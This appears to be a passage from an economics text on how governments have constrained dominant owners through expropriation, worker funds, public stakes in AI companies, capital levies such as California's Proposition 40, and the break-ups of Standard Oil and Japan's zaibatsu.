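A few governments carried out most expropriations. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, attributed 374 of 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985 to 28 of the more than 300 governments he studied. Nineteen of the 28 had come to power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence. Their leaders were typically committed nationalists who had the army's support and no strong rival at home. Seven others, including Salvador Allende's in Chile, came to power peacefully but also had military backing when they began.

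The business scholar Michael Minor doubted that political turmoil did much to explain expropriation. In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, he repeated an earlier study of 50 countries and found that internal violence accounted for only 6.5 per cent of the variation in how much they expropriated. In 35 of the countries, violence had fallen since the previous decade. He thought economic trouble, especially unstable export earnings, led to both unrest and expropriation. But the fall in violence is consistent with Kennedy's account, since a government that has just won a struggle for power may have a calmer country and be freer to expropriate.

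After 1980 the number of acts fell to a handful a year. Minor (1994) followed the count to 1992 and found no revival, as governments were promising to protect foreign investors and selling state companies. Kennedy lists four reasons Kobrin had suggested for the decline: governments had already nationalised nearly all the most sensitive industries, resentment of colonial rule was fading, officials had become better at regulating foreign firms, and countries in debt needed foreign money. Only the last of these clearly reflects the power of owners.

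### Iran and the limits of seizing an oilfield

In the spring of 1951 Iran's parliament nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which later became BP. It pumped nearly all the country's oil and ran the world's largest refinery, at Abadan. The British government owned just over half the company's shares, so Iran was expropriating another state.

Iran took over the wells and the refinery without much difficulty, but it could not sell the oil. The British technicians had left by October. The company threatened to sue anyone who bought from Iran, and in 1952 British forces forced the tanker *Rose Mary* into Aden, where a court awarded its cargo to the company. The other big Western oil firms refused to buy from Iran and pumped more in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq, so customers barely noticed the loss. Iran's output fell from over 600,000 barrels a day in 1950 to under 30,000 in 1952.

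In August 1953 American and British intelligence officers helped part of the Iranian army overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. The American government was probably more worried about communism than about a British company's property. The new Iranian government did not repeal the nationalisation, and the National Iranian Oil Company still formally owned the oilfields. But from 1954 a consortium of Western companies ran the industry and split the profits equally with the government. Anglo-Iranian lost its monopoly, receiving only 40 per cent of the consortium and having to let American firms have another 40.

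The threat of such a response deterred other governments. After Bolivia and Mexico nationalised oil in the late 1930s, the United States signalled that it would not accept another nationalisation, and Venezuela kept its oil industry mostly privately owned until 1976, according to *Political Conflict and Economic Growth in Post-Independence Venezuela* (2023).

### Aramco's owners sell

Saudi Arabia acquired a larger oil industry than Iran's without a boycott or a coup. Four American companies, the forerunners of Chevron and ExxonMobil, owned Aramco, which produced nearly all Saudi oil. The government bought 25 per cent of Aramco's assets in 1973, raised its holding to 60 per cent in 1974 and finished paying for the rest in 1980. It paid for the wells and equipment but not for the profits the companies might have earned from the oil. The American companies continued to run much of the business,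 train Saudi engineers and buy most of the output. A Saudi state company formally took over the operation only in 1988.

Some of this was good Saudi judgement, since the government never lost the technicians or the customers. But the market had also changed. In 1951 other countries could easily replace Iran's oil, whereas in 1973 there was little spare capacity anywhere. Several other producers were also nationalising at the time, which made it less risky for each of them because oil companies can hardly boycott all their suppliers (Mahdavi 2014). State companies now control about 90 per cent of oil and gas reserves, according to Texas National Security Review's *Nationalizing Natural Resources*.

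### Chile and the price of copper mines

Resources' *Expropriating the Foreigner* explains that by the early 1970s most countries accepted that a state could take foreigners' property and were arguing about compensation instead. Chile's Congress voted unanimously in July 1971 to nationalise the large copper mines, in which the American companies Anaconda and Kennecott held big stakes. Under the law, the companies would receive the mines' book value, minus any "excess profits" President Allende chose to deduct.

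Allende treated any annual return above 12 per cent since 1955 as excess. A mine with a book value of 100 that had earned 20 a year for 16 years would have an excess profit of 8 a year, or 128 in all. Deducting this from the book value would leave the owner with nothing and, on paper, owing Chile 28. The actual deductions of $774 million eliminated the compensation Chile owed Anaconda and Kennecott.

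The United States cut off most new loans, and Kennecott asked European courts to seize shipments of Chilean copper. The price of copper had also fallen, so Chile's shortage of foreign currency had several causes. The armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973, and the new military government agreed the following year to pay the two companies more than $300 million. It chose to keep the mines, even though it wanted to please foreign investors and returned some of the large farms. On the third of the four tests, the companies therefore recovered some of their money but none of their property. The mines still belong to the state company Codelco, and from 1976 a tenth of its export sales went to the armed forces.

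### When governments take oil companies

Nationalization is puzzling because a government could instead raise taxes and leave a more efficient company to run the business. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) explains why governments sometimes nationalize anyway.

Suppose a foreign company makes a profit of 100 a year from an oilfield and pays 60 per cent of it in tax. A state company would run the field less well and make 50. If the government seizes the field, it gains the company's 40 this year and loses 10 in every later year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, those future losses are worth 100 today, so the government leaves the field alone. But if a jump in the oil price raises this year's profit to 400, the company's share is 160, and the government gains more than it loses by seizing the field.

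A tax that rose to 80 per cent in good years would remove the temptation, because the company would then keep only 80. But the company would have to trust the government to lower the rate again when prices fell, because the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer, as VoxEU's summary of an earlier version of the research puts it. English merchants had the same commitment problem with the Stuart kings.

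The earlier version covered 73 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002, and the published article extended the period to 2006. Both found that governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was high and when political institutions were weak. In the earlier version, the result for institutions held whether they were measured by democracy or by legal and political checks on the executive. It also held when comparing different years in the same country, so it can't be explained by some countries simply having both weak courts and a tendency to nationalise.

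The effect of prices is harder to isolate because most of the cases date from the 1970s, when prices were high but governments were also watching one another nationalize successfully. The result for institutions fits Albertus's finding that dictatorships have redistributed land more often than democracies, and it gives some reason to doubt that democracies will restrain dominant owners.

### What happened to output and investment

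According to VoxEU, expropriations in the oil industry have reduced output and national income, and studies of privatisation generally find that private owners run firms more efficiently. Some of that difference may arise because governments often privatise firms they expect to do well.

Some nationalizations depend on whether skilled staff stay. Venezuela's long wait before nationalizing its oil industry in 1976 probably helped the state oil company, PDVSA, to succeed at first, according to *Political Conflict and Economic Growth in Post-Independence Venezuela*. When PDVSA's staff joined a strike against President Hugo Chávez in 2002, he kept control of the oilfields and dismissed about 18,000 employees, nearly half the workforce. Venezuela's oil output never returned to its earlier level, though later underinvestment and American sanctions also contributed. The strike showed that employees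 of a state company can withhold their skills just as a foreign owner can, and that a government may accept lost output to defeat them.

Zambia took a majority of its copper industry more mildly. In August 1969 President Kenneth Kaunda invited the foreign mining companies to sell the state 51 per cent of their shares, as Minor recounts. At first the companies kept contracts to manage the mines, so the state owned most of the shares but didn't control daily operations. It later took over management too. Copper output fell from about 700,000 tonnes a year to about 250,000 by 2000, when the government finished selling the mines to private investors. Low copper prices and expensive transport routes would have hurt any owner, but the state had also invested too little.

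Foreign investors return sooner after an expropriation than one might expect. *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) describes repeated cycles in which foreign companies invest in mines and oilfields, lose them and later come back. Bolivia, Ecuador, Russia and Venezuela all expropriated foreign investors in industries that they had nationalised before. The paper also cites evidence that countries likely to expropriate are relatively successful at attracting foreign investment in natural resources.

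An oil company has to go where the oil is, so its threat to stay away is less convincing. Investors who can build elsewhere will probably be less patient with governments. A data centre, for example, needs land, power and a network connection, which many countries can offer.

### Sweden's plan to take ownership gradually

In the 1970s Sweden's main trade union federation proposed to gradually transfer ownership of most large companies to workers' funds. Unions had been asking for similar pay for similar work across the economy. This raised wages at weak firms but left the most profitable ones paying less than they could afford, and their shareholders kept the difference. The federation asked one of its economists, Rudolf Meidner, for a remedy, and its congress approved his plan in 1976.

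Each large company would put a fifth of its annual profit into new shares and give them to funds run by the unions. The money would stay in the company. Suppose a company is worth 100 and makes a profit of 10. It issues shares worth 2, so the total grows by about 2 per cent and the old shareholders' part of it shrinks. If that happened every year, the funds would own half the company after

ln 2 / ln 1.02 ≈ 35 years.

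With a profit rate of 20 per cent, the funds would need only about 18 years. They would take over more profitable companies sooner, which was the purpose of the plan.

Swedish employers saw the unions' plan for wage-earner funds as the end of private enterprise and campaigned against it for years. The Social Democrats, the unions' allies, lost office in September 1976 after 40 years in power. Nuclear energy was a bigger issue in that election, but the funds did not help. The party's leaders had never been enthusiastic about the plan and kept weakening it. In October 1983, after the party had returned to power, about 75,000 people marched through Stockholm against the funds. A photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, at his desk in parliament writing a rhyme that called the funds "a damned load of crap" that the party had now dragged all this way.

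The law parliament passed that December dropped the compulsory share issues and set up five regional funds, which bought ordinary shares with money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. No fund could hold 8 per cent or more of the votes in a listed company, and the funds received no new money after 1990. They acquired only a few per cent of the stock market. A centre-right government that took office in 1991 abolished them and spent much of the money on research foundations.

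Swedish owners therefore passed the second test on this subject, since a party that had governed for four decades gave up the strong version of a policy its own unions wanted. Public opinion helped them, as polls showed that the plan was unpopular and many union members were indifferent to it. Open campaigning by employers explains the outcome better than a fall in investment does, because there was no obvious capital strike. Swedish share prices rose strongly in 1983 and for most of the rest of the decade, which suggests that the final law did not frighten investors much.

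A slow transfer also gave opponents several elections to stop it. Meidner's funds would have needed the support of every Swedish government for a generation. Allende nationalized Chile's copper mines in one vote, and even the military dictatorship that followed didn't give them back.

### Public stakes in American companies

In 2025 the American government began acquiring stakes in companies by agreement, and politicians have proposed much larger stakes in AI companies. In August 2025 the government received about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, nearly all of which it had already awarded the company in subsidies. The stake was worth $67 billion by July 2026, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*.

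On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public half of the largest AI companies through a one-time 50 per cent tax paid in shares. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports his estimate that a national fund would receive nearly $7 trillion of stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government all at once, whereas companies under Meidner's plan would have issued shares to the unions gradually. If the company issued more shares later, the government could take enough to keep its half.

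The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value every year. If it held $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. The payment would be annual, although the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes it as monthly. Sanders told AP that the public would not lose money even if an AI bubble burst. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, but if their price halved, the payments would eventually halve too. Reason argues that the bill would depress the companies' value.

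The bill covers any company with annual receipts of $200 million or more in a broad range of businesses, including data centres and advanced robotics, so Reason expects it to apply to Nvidia, Tesla and Dell as well as to AI developers. Companies would also have to separate their AI businesses from their other operations. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress sits in January 2027. Owners would then have time to campaign against it, as Swedish employers did, and would probably argue in court that the government was taking their property without compensation.

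OpenAI has suggested something much smaller. According to Artvoice, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 on early talks about giving the government 5 per cent of the company, worth $42.6 billion at its most recent valuation. The proposal also included similar stakes in Anthropic, Google and Meta. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a donation of 1 to 5 per cent and says the company had been discussing the idea with White House officials for more than a year. OpenAI declined to comment on the July report, the other companies had not publicly agreed, and any deal would probably need an act of Congress.

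President Donald Trump has spoken favorably of public stakes, telling reporters that government ownership in AI "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", AP reports. He has not endorsed Sanders's version, and it is unclear from his remark whether the government would have any say in how the companies are run.

### Dividends, votes and conflicting aims

The U.S. government's recent stakes in companies differ mainly in whether they give it money, control or both. At Intel, it gains if the share price rises but has little control as a shareholder, because it has no seat on the board and has agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the government received a single "golden share" that pays no dividend but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing particular plants.

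Sanders's fund would combine payments to citizens with voting power. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint directors in proportion to the fund's stake. If Meta issued the government as many votes as now exist, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 61 per cent to about 30, and he would no longer win every vote by himself. Citizens would receive the payments, but the commissioners would control the votes, much as officials controlled nationalised factories. If the AI companies paid no dividends, the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments, which would reduce its votes. Selling 5 per cent of its holding each year would halve the holding in about 14 years.

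A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give the government little control even if the shares carried full votes, because a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors. The stake could still affect how the government behaves. According to Artvoice, officials had recently held up the release of one of OpenAI's models and made Anthropic restrict access to its most advanced ones. Artvoice interprets the offer as a request to be treated as a partner rather than a company to regulate. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, also raises the problem of regulatory conflicts. If officials delayed a model for safety tests and the delay reduced its developer's value by $10 billion, the public would lose $500 million with a 5 per cent stake and $5 billion with the 50 per cent stake Sanders proposes.

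Shares in four leading AI developers would give the government a reason to protect those four from a new rival. Corporate tax doesn't create the same conflict, even though the 21 per cent of American companies' taxable profits that the government collects is a larger interest than a 5 per cent shareholding. The tax applies to every company, so the government has no reason to care which one earns the profit.

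The conflict is sharpest in Sanders's programme. Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* reports that he also wants a national moratorium on new AI data centres and says Americans must be able to slow the technology down. His commissioners would have the votes to slow AI at the companies they half owned. But if doing so hurt profits, it would also cut a payment that every household had come to expect.

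## Capital levies and wealth taxes

Sanders's bill would impose a capital levy, a one-time tax on wealth, though governments have usually collected such levies in money rather than shares. An annual wealth tax also falls on what people own, but owners expect it each year and can plan around it in a way they can't with a surprise levy.

### Why surprise matters

Suppose a woman has saved £1 million when her government announces a 20 per cent levy on whatever its residents owned last week. She owes £200,000 even if she now moves to Monaco or spends the money, because the bill depends on where she lived and what she owned then.

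But fear of another levy may discourage her from saving more. If she earns 5 per cent a year and sees a one-in-ten chance of another 20 per cent levy within a year, her expected return falls to 2.9 per cent. The economist Michael Keen, writing for the IMF (2013), thought the damage would spread to other taxes. Investors might wonder whether the same government would suddenly stop letting them deduct interest on old loans.

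Eichengreen (1989), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, explains how a government could in principle avoid creating this fear. It would impose a levy only after an event that people had allowed for in advance, that anyone could verify and that the government couldn't cause. A foreign invasion might qualify. Owners would then have no reason to expect a levy in an ordinary year, and saving need not fall even if they knew another invasion would bring another levy.

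In practice, property owners resist, and in a democracy their objections cause delay. Owners use the time to move money abroad, which reduces what the levy can raise. Meanwhile, the emergency that justified the levy recedes. Eichengreen concluded that levies had succeeded only in cases like Japan after the Second World War, where an occupying power suppressed much of the democratic process. Because foreigners had imposed the levy, it did less harm to the reputation of later Japanese governments.

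Even a successful one-off levy does little about capital that keeps growing faster than everyone else's. In the earlier example, AI-held capital grew by 20 per cent a year and other capital by 5 per cent. If we ignore where the revenue goes, a single levy that took half of the AI systems' capital would set them back by only

ln 2 / ln 1.143 ≈ 5 years.

The 12.5 per cent levy that froze their share had to recur every year, so it could not be a surprise.

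### The levies after the First World War

Governments came out of the First World War with enormous debts, and many voters thought the rich should pay them. Germany's 1919 capital levy had rates from 10 to 65 per cent and gave owners about three decades to pay, longer for land. By 1923 hyperinflation had made the remaining instalments worthless. According to O'Donovan's *One-off wealth taxes* (2021), the German and Austrian levies also caused substantial capital flight. In Hungary, big landowners and small farmers together opposed a levy, and the government soon repealed it. Swiss voters rejected a levy by 87 to 13 per cent in a referendum in December 1922.

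Italy's levy of 1920 had rates of up to 50 per cent, but owners could take up to 20 years to pay. According to Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, Eichengreen considered it the nearest thing to a success in the 1920s but thought it misleading to call it a capital levy, because it worked more like a tax on income from capital. Brassac also reports that Eichengreen called Czechoslovakia's levy "marginally successful". The Czechoslovak government acted quickly, controlled the movement of capital and reserved the revenue for the costs of founding a new state, but O'Donovan notes that the levy raised only about half of what officials had expected.

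Much of the Czechoslovak levy fell on the country's German minority, which had no members in the assembly that passed it. Other governments have used levies to persecute minorities. Nazi Germany imposed one on Jews in 1938, and Turkey imposed one in 1942 that fell mainly on non-Muslims. Like Edward I's creditors, these groups had wealth but no power to block a law.

### Japan, West Germany and France

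Levies after the Second World War generally raised more money and met less resistance.

| | Germany, 1919 | France, 1945 | Japan, 1946–47 | West Germany, 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates | 10–65 per cent | 3–20 per cent | 25–90 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Time to pay | About 30 years, longer for land | 4 years | Mostly within a year | 30 years |
| Total yield, as a share of one year's national income | Little, after inflation | About 4–5 per cent | Over 10 per cent | About 60–70 per cent |
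| Who could block it | An elected parliament | A provisional government | The American occupation | An elected parliament |

The Japanese levy fell mainly on the richest 2 or 3 per cent of the population. The government had frozen bank deposits and replaced the old banknotes in February 1946, so people couldn't easily hide cash. Owners valued their own property, but officials could buy anything at its declared price. An owner in the 25 per cent bracket who declared a villa worth 1 million yen at 400,000 would save 150,000 in tax, but she would lose 600,000 if officials bought it. Undervaluing property would therefore be profitable on average unless officials bought at least one undervalued villa in four. At a tax rate of 90 per cent they would have to buy nine in ten, so the threat was weakest against the largest fortunes.

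West Germany's Equalisation of Burdens law was designed instead to share out losses from the war. Bombing had destroyed some families' homes, and millions of refugees had arrived from the east with almost nothing, while other people's property had survived intact. The law charged each owner half of what they had held on 21 June 1948, when a new currency came in, payable over 30 years. O'Donovan explains that the 50 per cent rate was meant to suggest an equal sharing of losses, and that officials chose 30 years because owners needed that long to pay without damaging the economy.

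A Hamburg family with no exemptions, whose house and shop were worth 60,000 marks after debts, would have owed 30,000 marks. Spread over 30 years, that was 1,000 marks a year before interest, or 1.67 per cent of the property's original value. The interest rate depended on the type of property. At an illustrative rate of 4 per cent, equal annual payments would have been 1,735 marks. If the property earned 6 per cent a year, or 3,600 marks, the family could have paid with a little under half of that income and kept the shop.

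The bill also shrank relative to the family's wealth, because the law fixed it in marks. If the property rose in value by 5 per cent a year, the annual payment would fall from 2.9 per cent of its value to 1.4 per cent after 15 years. Nationally, revenue fell from over 2.3 per cent of GDP at first to less than 1 per cent by the early 1960s. Owners lost a great deal of income but seldom had to give up their property.

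France collected much less because its rates were lower and inflation was far worse. About 2.4 million households filed returns, which covered some 85 per cent of private wealth by Brassac's estimate, but deductions cut the average bill to 3.7 per cent of taxable wealth. The levy also taxed wartime gains at up to 100 per cent, yet the average bill on declared gains was about 9 per cent. Prices were rising by around 50 per cent a year, so someone who paid a year late paid a third less in real terms. Brassac calculates that taxpayers owed about 12 per cent of 1945 national income in total, but paid only 2.1 per cent of national income in 1946, 1.2 per cent in 1947 and 0.3 per cent in 1948.

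O'Donovan argues that Eichengreen's conclusion was too pessimistic because he left out Europe's levies after 1945. West German politicians negotiated theirs for years in an elected parliament, and it raised far more than Japan's. The delay didn't undermine the levy because the bill depended on what people had owned in 1948, so nothing an owner did in 1951 could reduce it. Strict controls on foreign exchange also made it hard to send money abroad.

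The West German case still partly supports Eichengreen's view. The Allies had run the currency reform that set the levy's valuation date, and had told German legislators to share out the costs of the war. Rapid growth then made the instalments easy to pay. West Germany is good evidence that an elected parliament can impose a heavy levy, but its parliament did so in conditions that few others have faced.

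### Why high taxes on the rich followed mass wars

Nearly all these levies followed a world war, and so did the highest taxes on incomes and inheritances. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, compares top tax rates in 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America, from 1800 to 2013, and finds that they rose most in countries that fought wars with mass armies. In Britain the top rate of income tax rose from about 8 per cent in 1913 to over 50 per cent in 1918, and in the United States it rose from 7 to 77 per cent. Rates rose much less in neutral countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands.

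Democracy alone had done little to raise top tax rates. Nearly all French men could vote from 1848, but France had no general income tax until the First World War. Inequality doesn't explain these rates well either. Wealth was extremely concentrated before 1914, when rates were low. From the 1980s, American inequality grew while the top rate fell.

Scheve and Stasavage think voters tax the rich heavily when they believe the state has unfairly favored the rich. People have a strong reason to believe this when a government conscripts young men and lets factory owners profit from army contracts. Campaigners in the First World War demanded the "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. Peacetime arguments, such as the claim that the rich can afford to pay more, have persuaded fewer voters.

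Wars also create an urgent need for money, and the First World War brought a revolution in Russia that frightened owners everywhere. Scheve and Stasavage answer that a need for money alone doesn't explain why governments raised rates so much more for the rich than for everyone else. Their evidence covers 20 countries over two centuries, but it depends heavily on two wars that struck many countries at once, so it contains fewer independent cases than it appears to. If they are right, governments that fight with drones and small professional armies will find it harder to justify taxing the rich so heavily, because they will have no conscripts to compensate.

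### California's Proposition 40

In November 2026 California voted on a peacetime levy, Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The tax would have excluded real estate and some retirement assets. A founder with $20 billion of taxable assets would have owed $1 billion. Most of the revenue would have replaced federal healthcare money that Congress had cut in 2025. The healthcare workers' union behind the measure was therefore seeking compensation for the cuts, which were not comparable to a war.

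The tax would have applied to billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, even if they left later. But the union had announced its proposal in the autumn of 2025, which gave them a few months to leave before the deadline.

California voters rejected Proposition 40, a billionaire tax, by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent in the 9 November count reported in *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (Hwang, 2026). In the same count, Proposition 42, a rival measure that bars such taxes, led by 51.6 to 48.4 per cent. CBS News later projected that Proposition 42 had passed, with 51.3 per cent in favour. All these figures predate the state's certification of the results.

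Published totals for the opponents' spending differ because they cover different things. The main committee against the tax raised more than $333 million, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Hwang put spending against Proposition 40 at $378 million. Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026) reported that donors gave more than half a billion dollars to defeat the tax and support two measures designed to nullify it. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $130 million. The union spent just over $32 million.

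If the tax would have cost billionaires $30 billion, a $500 million campaign against it was worth the money to them as a group as long as it reduced the tax's chance of passing by at least 1.7 percentage points.

The $30 billion estimate comes from a Stanford study, while supporters of the tax expected $100 billion. According to CBS News, the study found that billionaires who had already left, including Brin, his co-founder Larry Page and the investor Peter Thiel, had taken about $540 billion, or 30 per cent, of the state's billionaire wealth with them. That implies an original total of about $1,800 billion, on which a 5 per cent tax would raise $90 billion. Without the departed fortunes, it would raise $63 billion. The departures therefore explain less than half the gap, and the rest must come from other assumptions, such as how much tax the remaining billionaires could avoid.

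Opponents also warned that California would lose the annual income tax paid by departing billionaires. A group of economists who supported the measure, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, replied that this was a small sum. They calculated that between 2019 and 2025 billionaires had paid state income tax equal to 1.6 per cent of a $1.4 trillion gain in their wealth, which comes to $22 billion, or between $3 billion and $4 billion a year. Even if every billionaire left, the lost income tax would take eight or nine years to equal the Stanford study's estimate of the levy's revenue. This leaves out any companies and employees that followed the billionaires, though the economists said the state had attracted more venture funding since the union proposed the tax.

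Mark Zuckerberg, who could have lost some control of Meta as well as money, promised to stay for eight years. He made a deal with the company to help him pay the tax without reducing his stake.

### What defeated the tax

Proposition 40 would have passed if about three voters in every hundred had switched sides, so any one of several things could have decided the result.

Money is the obvious explanation, and there is some evidence that the advertising worked. Support fell during the campaign, and a late poll found 50 per cent of likely voters opposed, according to the Los Angeles Times. A union official, Tia Orr, said the advertisements also reduced support for Proposition 3, a separate measure to make an existing tax on high incomes permanent. Unions and their allies then spent about $80 million to save it, and it passed. But the billionaires also funded Proposition 41, which would have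 required audits of new special taxes, and voters rejected it. Campaigns also tend to attract large sums when the stakes are high and the result is in doubt, so the totals alone can't show how many votes the spending changed. Measuring that would require comparing similar voters who saw different amounts of advertising.

Many Democrats also opposed the tax. Governor Gavin Newsom fought it from early on and endorsed Proposition 42, and Xavier Becerra, whom voters chose to succeed him, also opposed it. In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2 per cent, but Newsom's office still considered the tax fundamentally flawed. The state Democratic Party supported it, while the main teachers' union and Planned Parenthood did not. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labour federation, told the Associated Press that this opposition made the measure harder to pass than if only billionaires had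 fought it, WFTV reported.

Some of these critics doubted the design because a single payment could not fund hospitals indefinitely and the measure did not guarantee how healthcare providers would share the money. The California Medical Association opposed it, although its members might have been expected to welcome more spending on healthcare.

Newsom's main objection, however, was that rich taxpayers would leave and the state would lose their income tax. The threat of exit therefore worked partly through officials who wanted to protect the state's revenue, as Block's theory predicts. It may also have worked on voters directly, since they could read that Brin and Page were already cutting their ties with the state. An auto glass technician near Sacramento told a reporter that he would like billionaires to have less money, but didn't believe "taxing them out of existence" would work.

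On the same day, voters in Washington upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and voters in Colorado adopted higher rates on high incomes. Opponents spent far less in both states than in California, which is consistent with spending having affected the California result. But these measures also taxed income, which is easier to measure than wealth and less novel to tax, and no governor led the campaign against them.

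The available evidence doesn't separate these causes. The most plausible account is that the threat of exit gave opponents a strong argument, prominent Democrats made it credible to their own voters, and money paid for wide publicity. Billionaires could buy the publicity, but they also needed the argument and the Democrats' backing for it.

Proposition 42 will make another attempt harder. It bans new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property, and legislators can't override it. It also bans retroactive taxes, so California could no longer use the kind of backdated assessment that made West Germany's levy so hard to escape. The union plans to return to the ballot in 2028, when voters could repeal the ban.

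Congress is not bound by Proposition 42 and, unlike California, it can tax Americans wherever they live. An American who moves from San Francisco to Miami stops owing California tax on most income, but still owes federal tax, even after moving abroad. Rich people who give up their citizenship generally have to pay tax on their unrealised gains first. Proposition 40's defeat is therefore good evidence that owners can constrain a state government whose border they can freely cross, but much weaker evidence that they can constrain a national one.

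## Breaking up dominant business groups

A national government can weaken dominant owners by splitting up the companies they control, without taxing them or making them poorer. The United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and the company's largest shareholder, John D. Rockefeller, became much richer. After 1945, however, Japan's great business families lost both their companies and most of their money.

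### Standard Oil

When Rockefeller incorporated Standard Oil in January 1870, it produced less than 4 per cent of America's refined oil and had more than 250 competitors, according to EBSCO. By the late nineteenth century it had as much as 90 per cent of the country's capacity to refine crude oil into kerosene, then the main petroleum product. By 1911 that share had dropped below 70 per cent. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* attributes the fall to new oilfields in Texas, rivals such as Texaco and Gulf, and Royal Dutch Shell's entry after Congress repealed a tariff in 1909. The institute is generally sceptical of antitrust law, but it is right that competition had weakened Standard Oil before any court split it up. The company was still by far the largest refiner, however.

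Ohio's supreme court ruled against the Standard Oil trust in 1892. The owners reorganised under New Jersey law, which let one company hold shares in others. In 1906 the federal government sued the New Jersey company, 70 of its companies and its leading officials under the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against monopolies. After a 15-month trial the court ordered the group to dissolve, and the US Supreme Court upheld the order on 15 May 1911, as the ABA Journal's *May 15 1911 Supreme Court Orders Standard Oil Breakup* recounts. The group became 34 independent companies, divided by region.

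The parent company handed its shares in the other 33 companies to its own shareholders. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the parent, so he came to own about a quarter of each company. If the group had been worth $600 million, his $150 million stake would have become 34 stakes worth $150 million in total.

Rockefeller's fortune tripled after the break-up of Standard Oil. *Titan Agonistes* (2004) tested several explanations for this and found them all inadequate. It also found that important news about the case had no statistically significant effect on Standard Oil's share price, so investors apparently didn't expect the break-up to cost them much. The break-up didn't necessarily make Rockefeller richer, since demand for petrol was growing quickly anyway.

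The Rockefeller family's control faded gradually after the court ordered Standard Oil's breakup. At first the same people owned all 34 companies, which had separate territories and little reason to compete. But each company had its own board, and the family's holdings shrank through gifts and sales, so Rockefeller's son needed other shareholders' votes to remove Standard Oil of Indiana's chairman in 1929. Some of the companies later recombined. Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, but the Rockefellers did not control the merged company.

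### Japan's zaibatsu

In 1945 Japan's four largest zaibatsu, or family-held business groups, held about a quarter of the capital that shareholders had paid into Japanese companies. The ten largest held about 35 per cent overall and about half in finance and heavy industry. Each family controlled its group through a pyramid of companies with a holding company at the top.

Japan's wartime government had already taken over some of the families' powers. In 1939 it abolished company boards' right to set dividends, and in 1943 it abolished their right to appoint managers. The American occupation then set out to remove the families completely. It froze the assets of 1,200 companies and 56 family members and transferred them to a liquidation commission, according to FindLaw's *Zaibatsu and “Keiretsu”*. The commission dissolved the top holding companies and sold their shares to the public, giving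 employees priority. The occupation barred family members from running the companies and removed well over a thousand senior executives, so younger managers took over.

The original plan was to pay the families for their shares with government bonds that they couldn't sell. But the capital levy of 1946–47 did more than the dissolution to destroy their fortunes. Selling the shares ended the families' control, and the levy took most of the money they might have used to buy it back.

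The occupation was less successful at splitting up the operating companies. A law of December 1947 allowed it to divide any company that was too dominant, and officials soon listed 325 candidates. Hadley (1970), who had worked on the policy as an occupation official, describes in *Antitrust in Japan* how the Japanese government resisted the wider programme while appearing to comply. As the Cold War developed, American defence planners began to put Japan's recovery ahead of reform, and conservative American businessmen supported them. The occupation eventually split only 11 of the 325 companies and made a few others give up plants or shares, while the big banks survived intact.

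Japan's new competition law was equally short-lived in its original form. It forbade a company to own even one share in a competitor, and Japanese businessmen regarded it as purely theoretical, according to *Antimonopoly Law of Japan*. Parliament relaxed it in 1949 and again in 1953, the year after the occupation ended. Companies from the old groups then bought shares in one another, borrowed from the same bank and sent their presidents to regular meetings.

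If 20 companies each own 2 per cent of every other company in the group, friendly companies hold 38 per cent of each one. That makes a hostile takeover very difficult, but no company can give the others orders. A zaibatsu family had been able to give such orders through its holding company. The groups partly returned as networks run by managers and bankers. Some families apparently bought back shares after 1952 and recovered particular businesses, but they never regained most of their control.

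### Two reforms without an occupying army

In the early 1930s a few holding companies controlled most of America's private electricity supply. One of the largest groups, built by Samuel Insull in Chicago, collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above a utility and generally restricted each group to one connected system.

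A Senate inquiry found that utility companies opposing the bill had sent Congress thousands of telegrams in the names of people who had never agreed to them. After the law passed, holding companies led by Electric Bond and Share kept up legal appeals for 11 years, according to Encyclopedia.pub, and Electric Bond and Share finished its break-up only in 1961. But the Securities and Exchange Commission kept enforcing the law, and the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. The holding companies' shareholders usually received shares in the separated utilities or money from their sale. Congress repealed the law in 2005.

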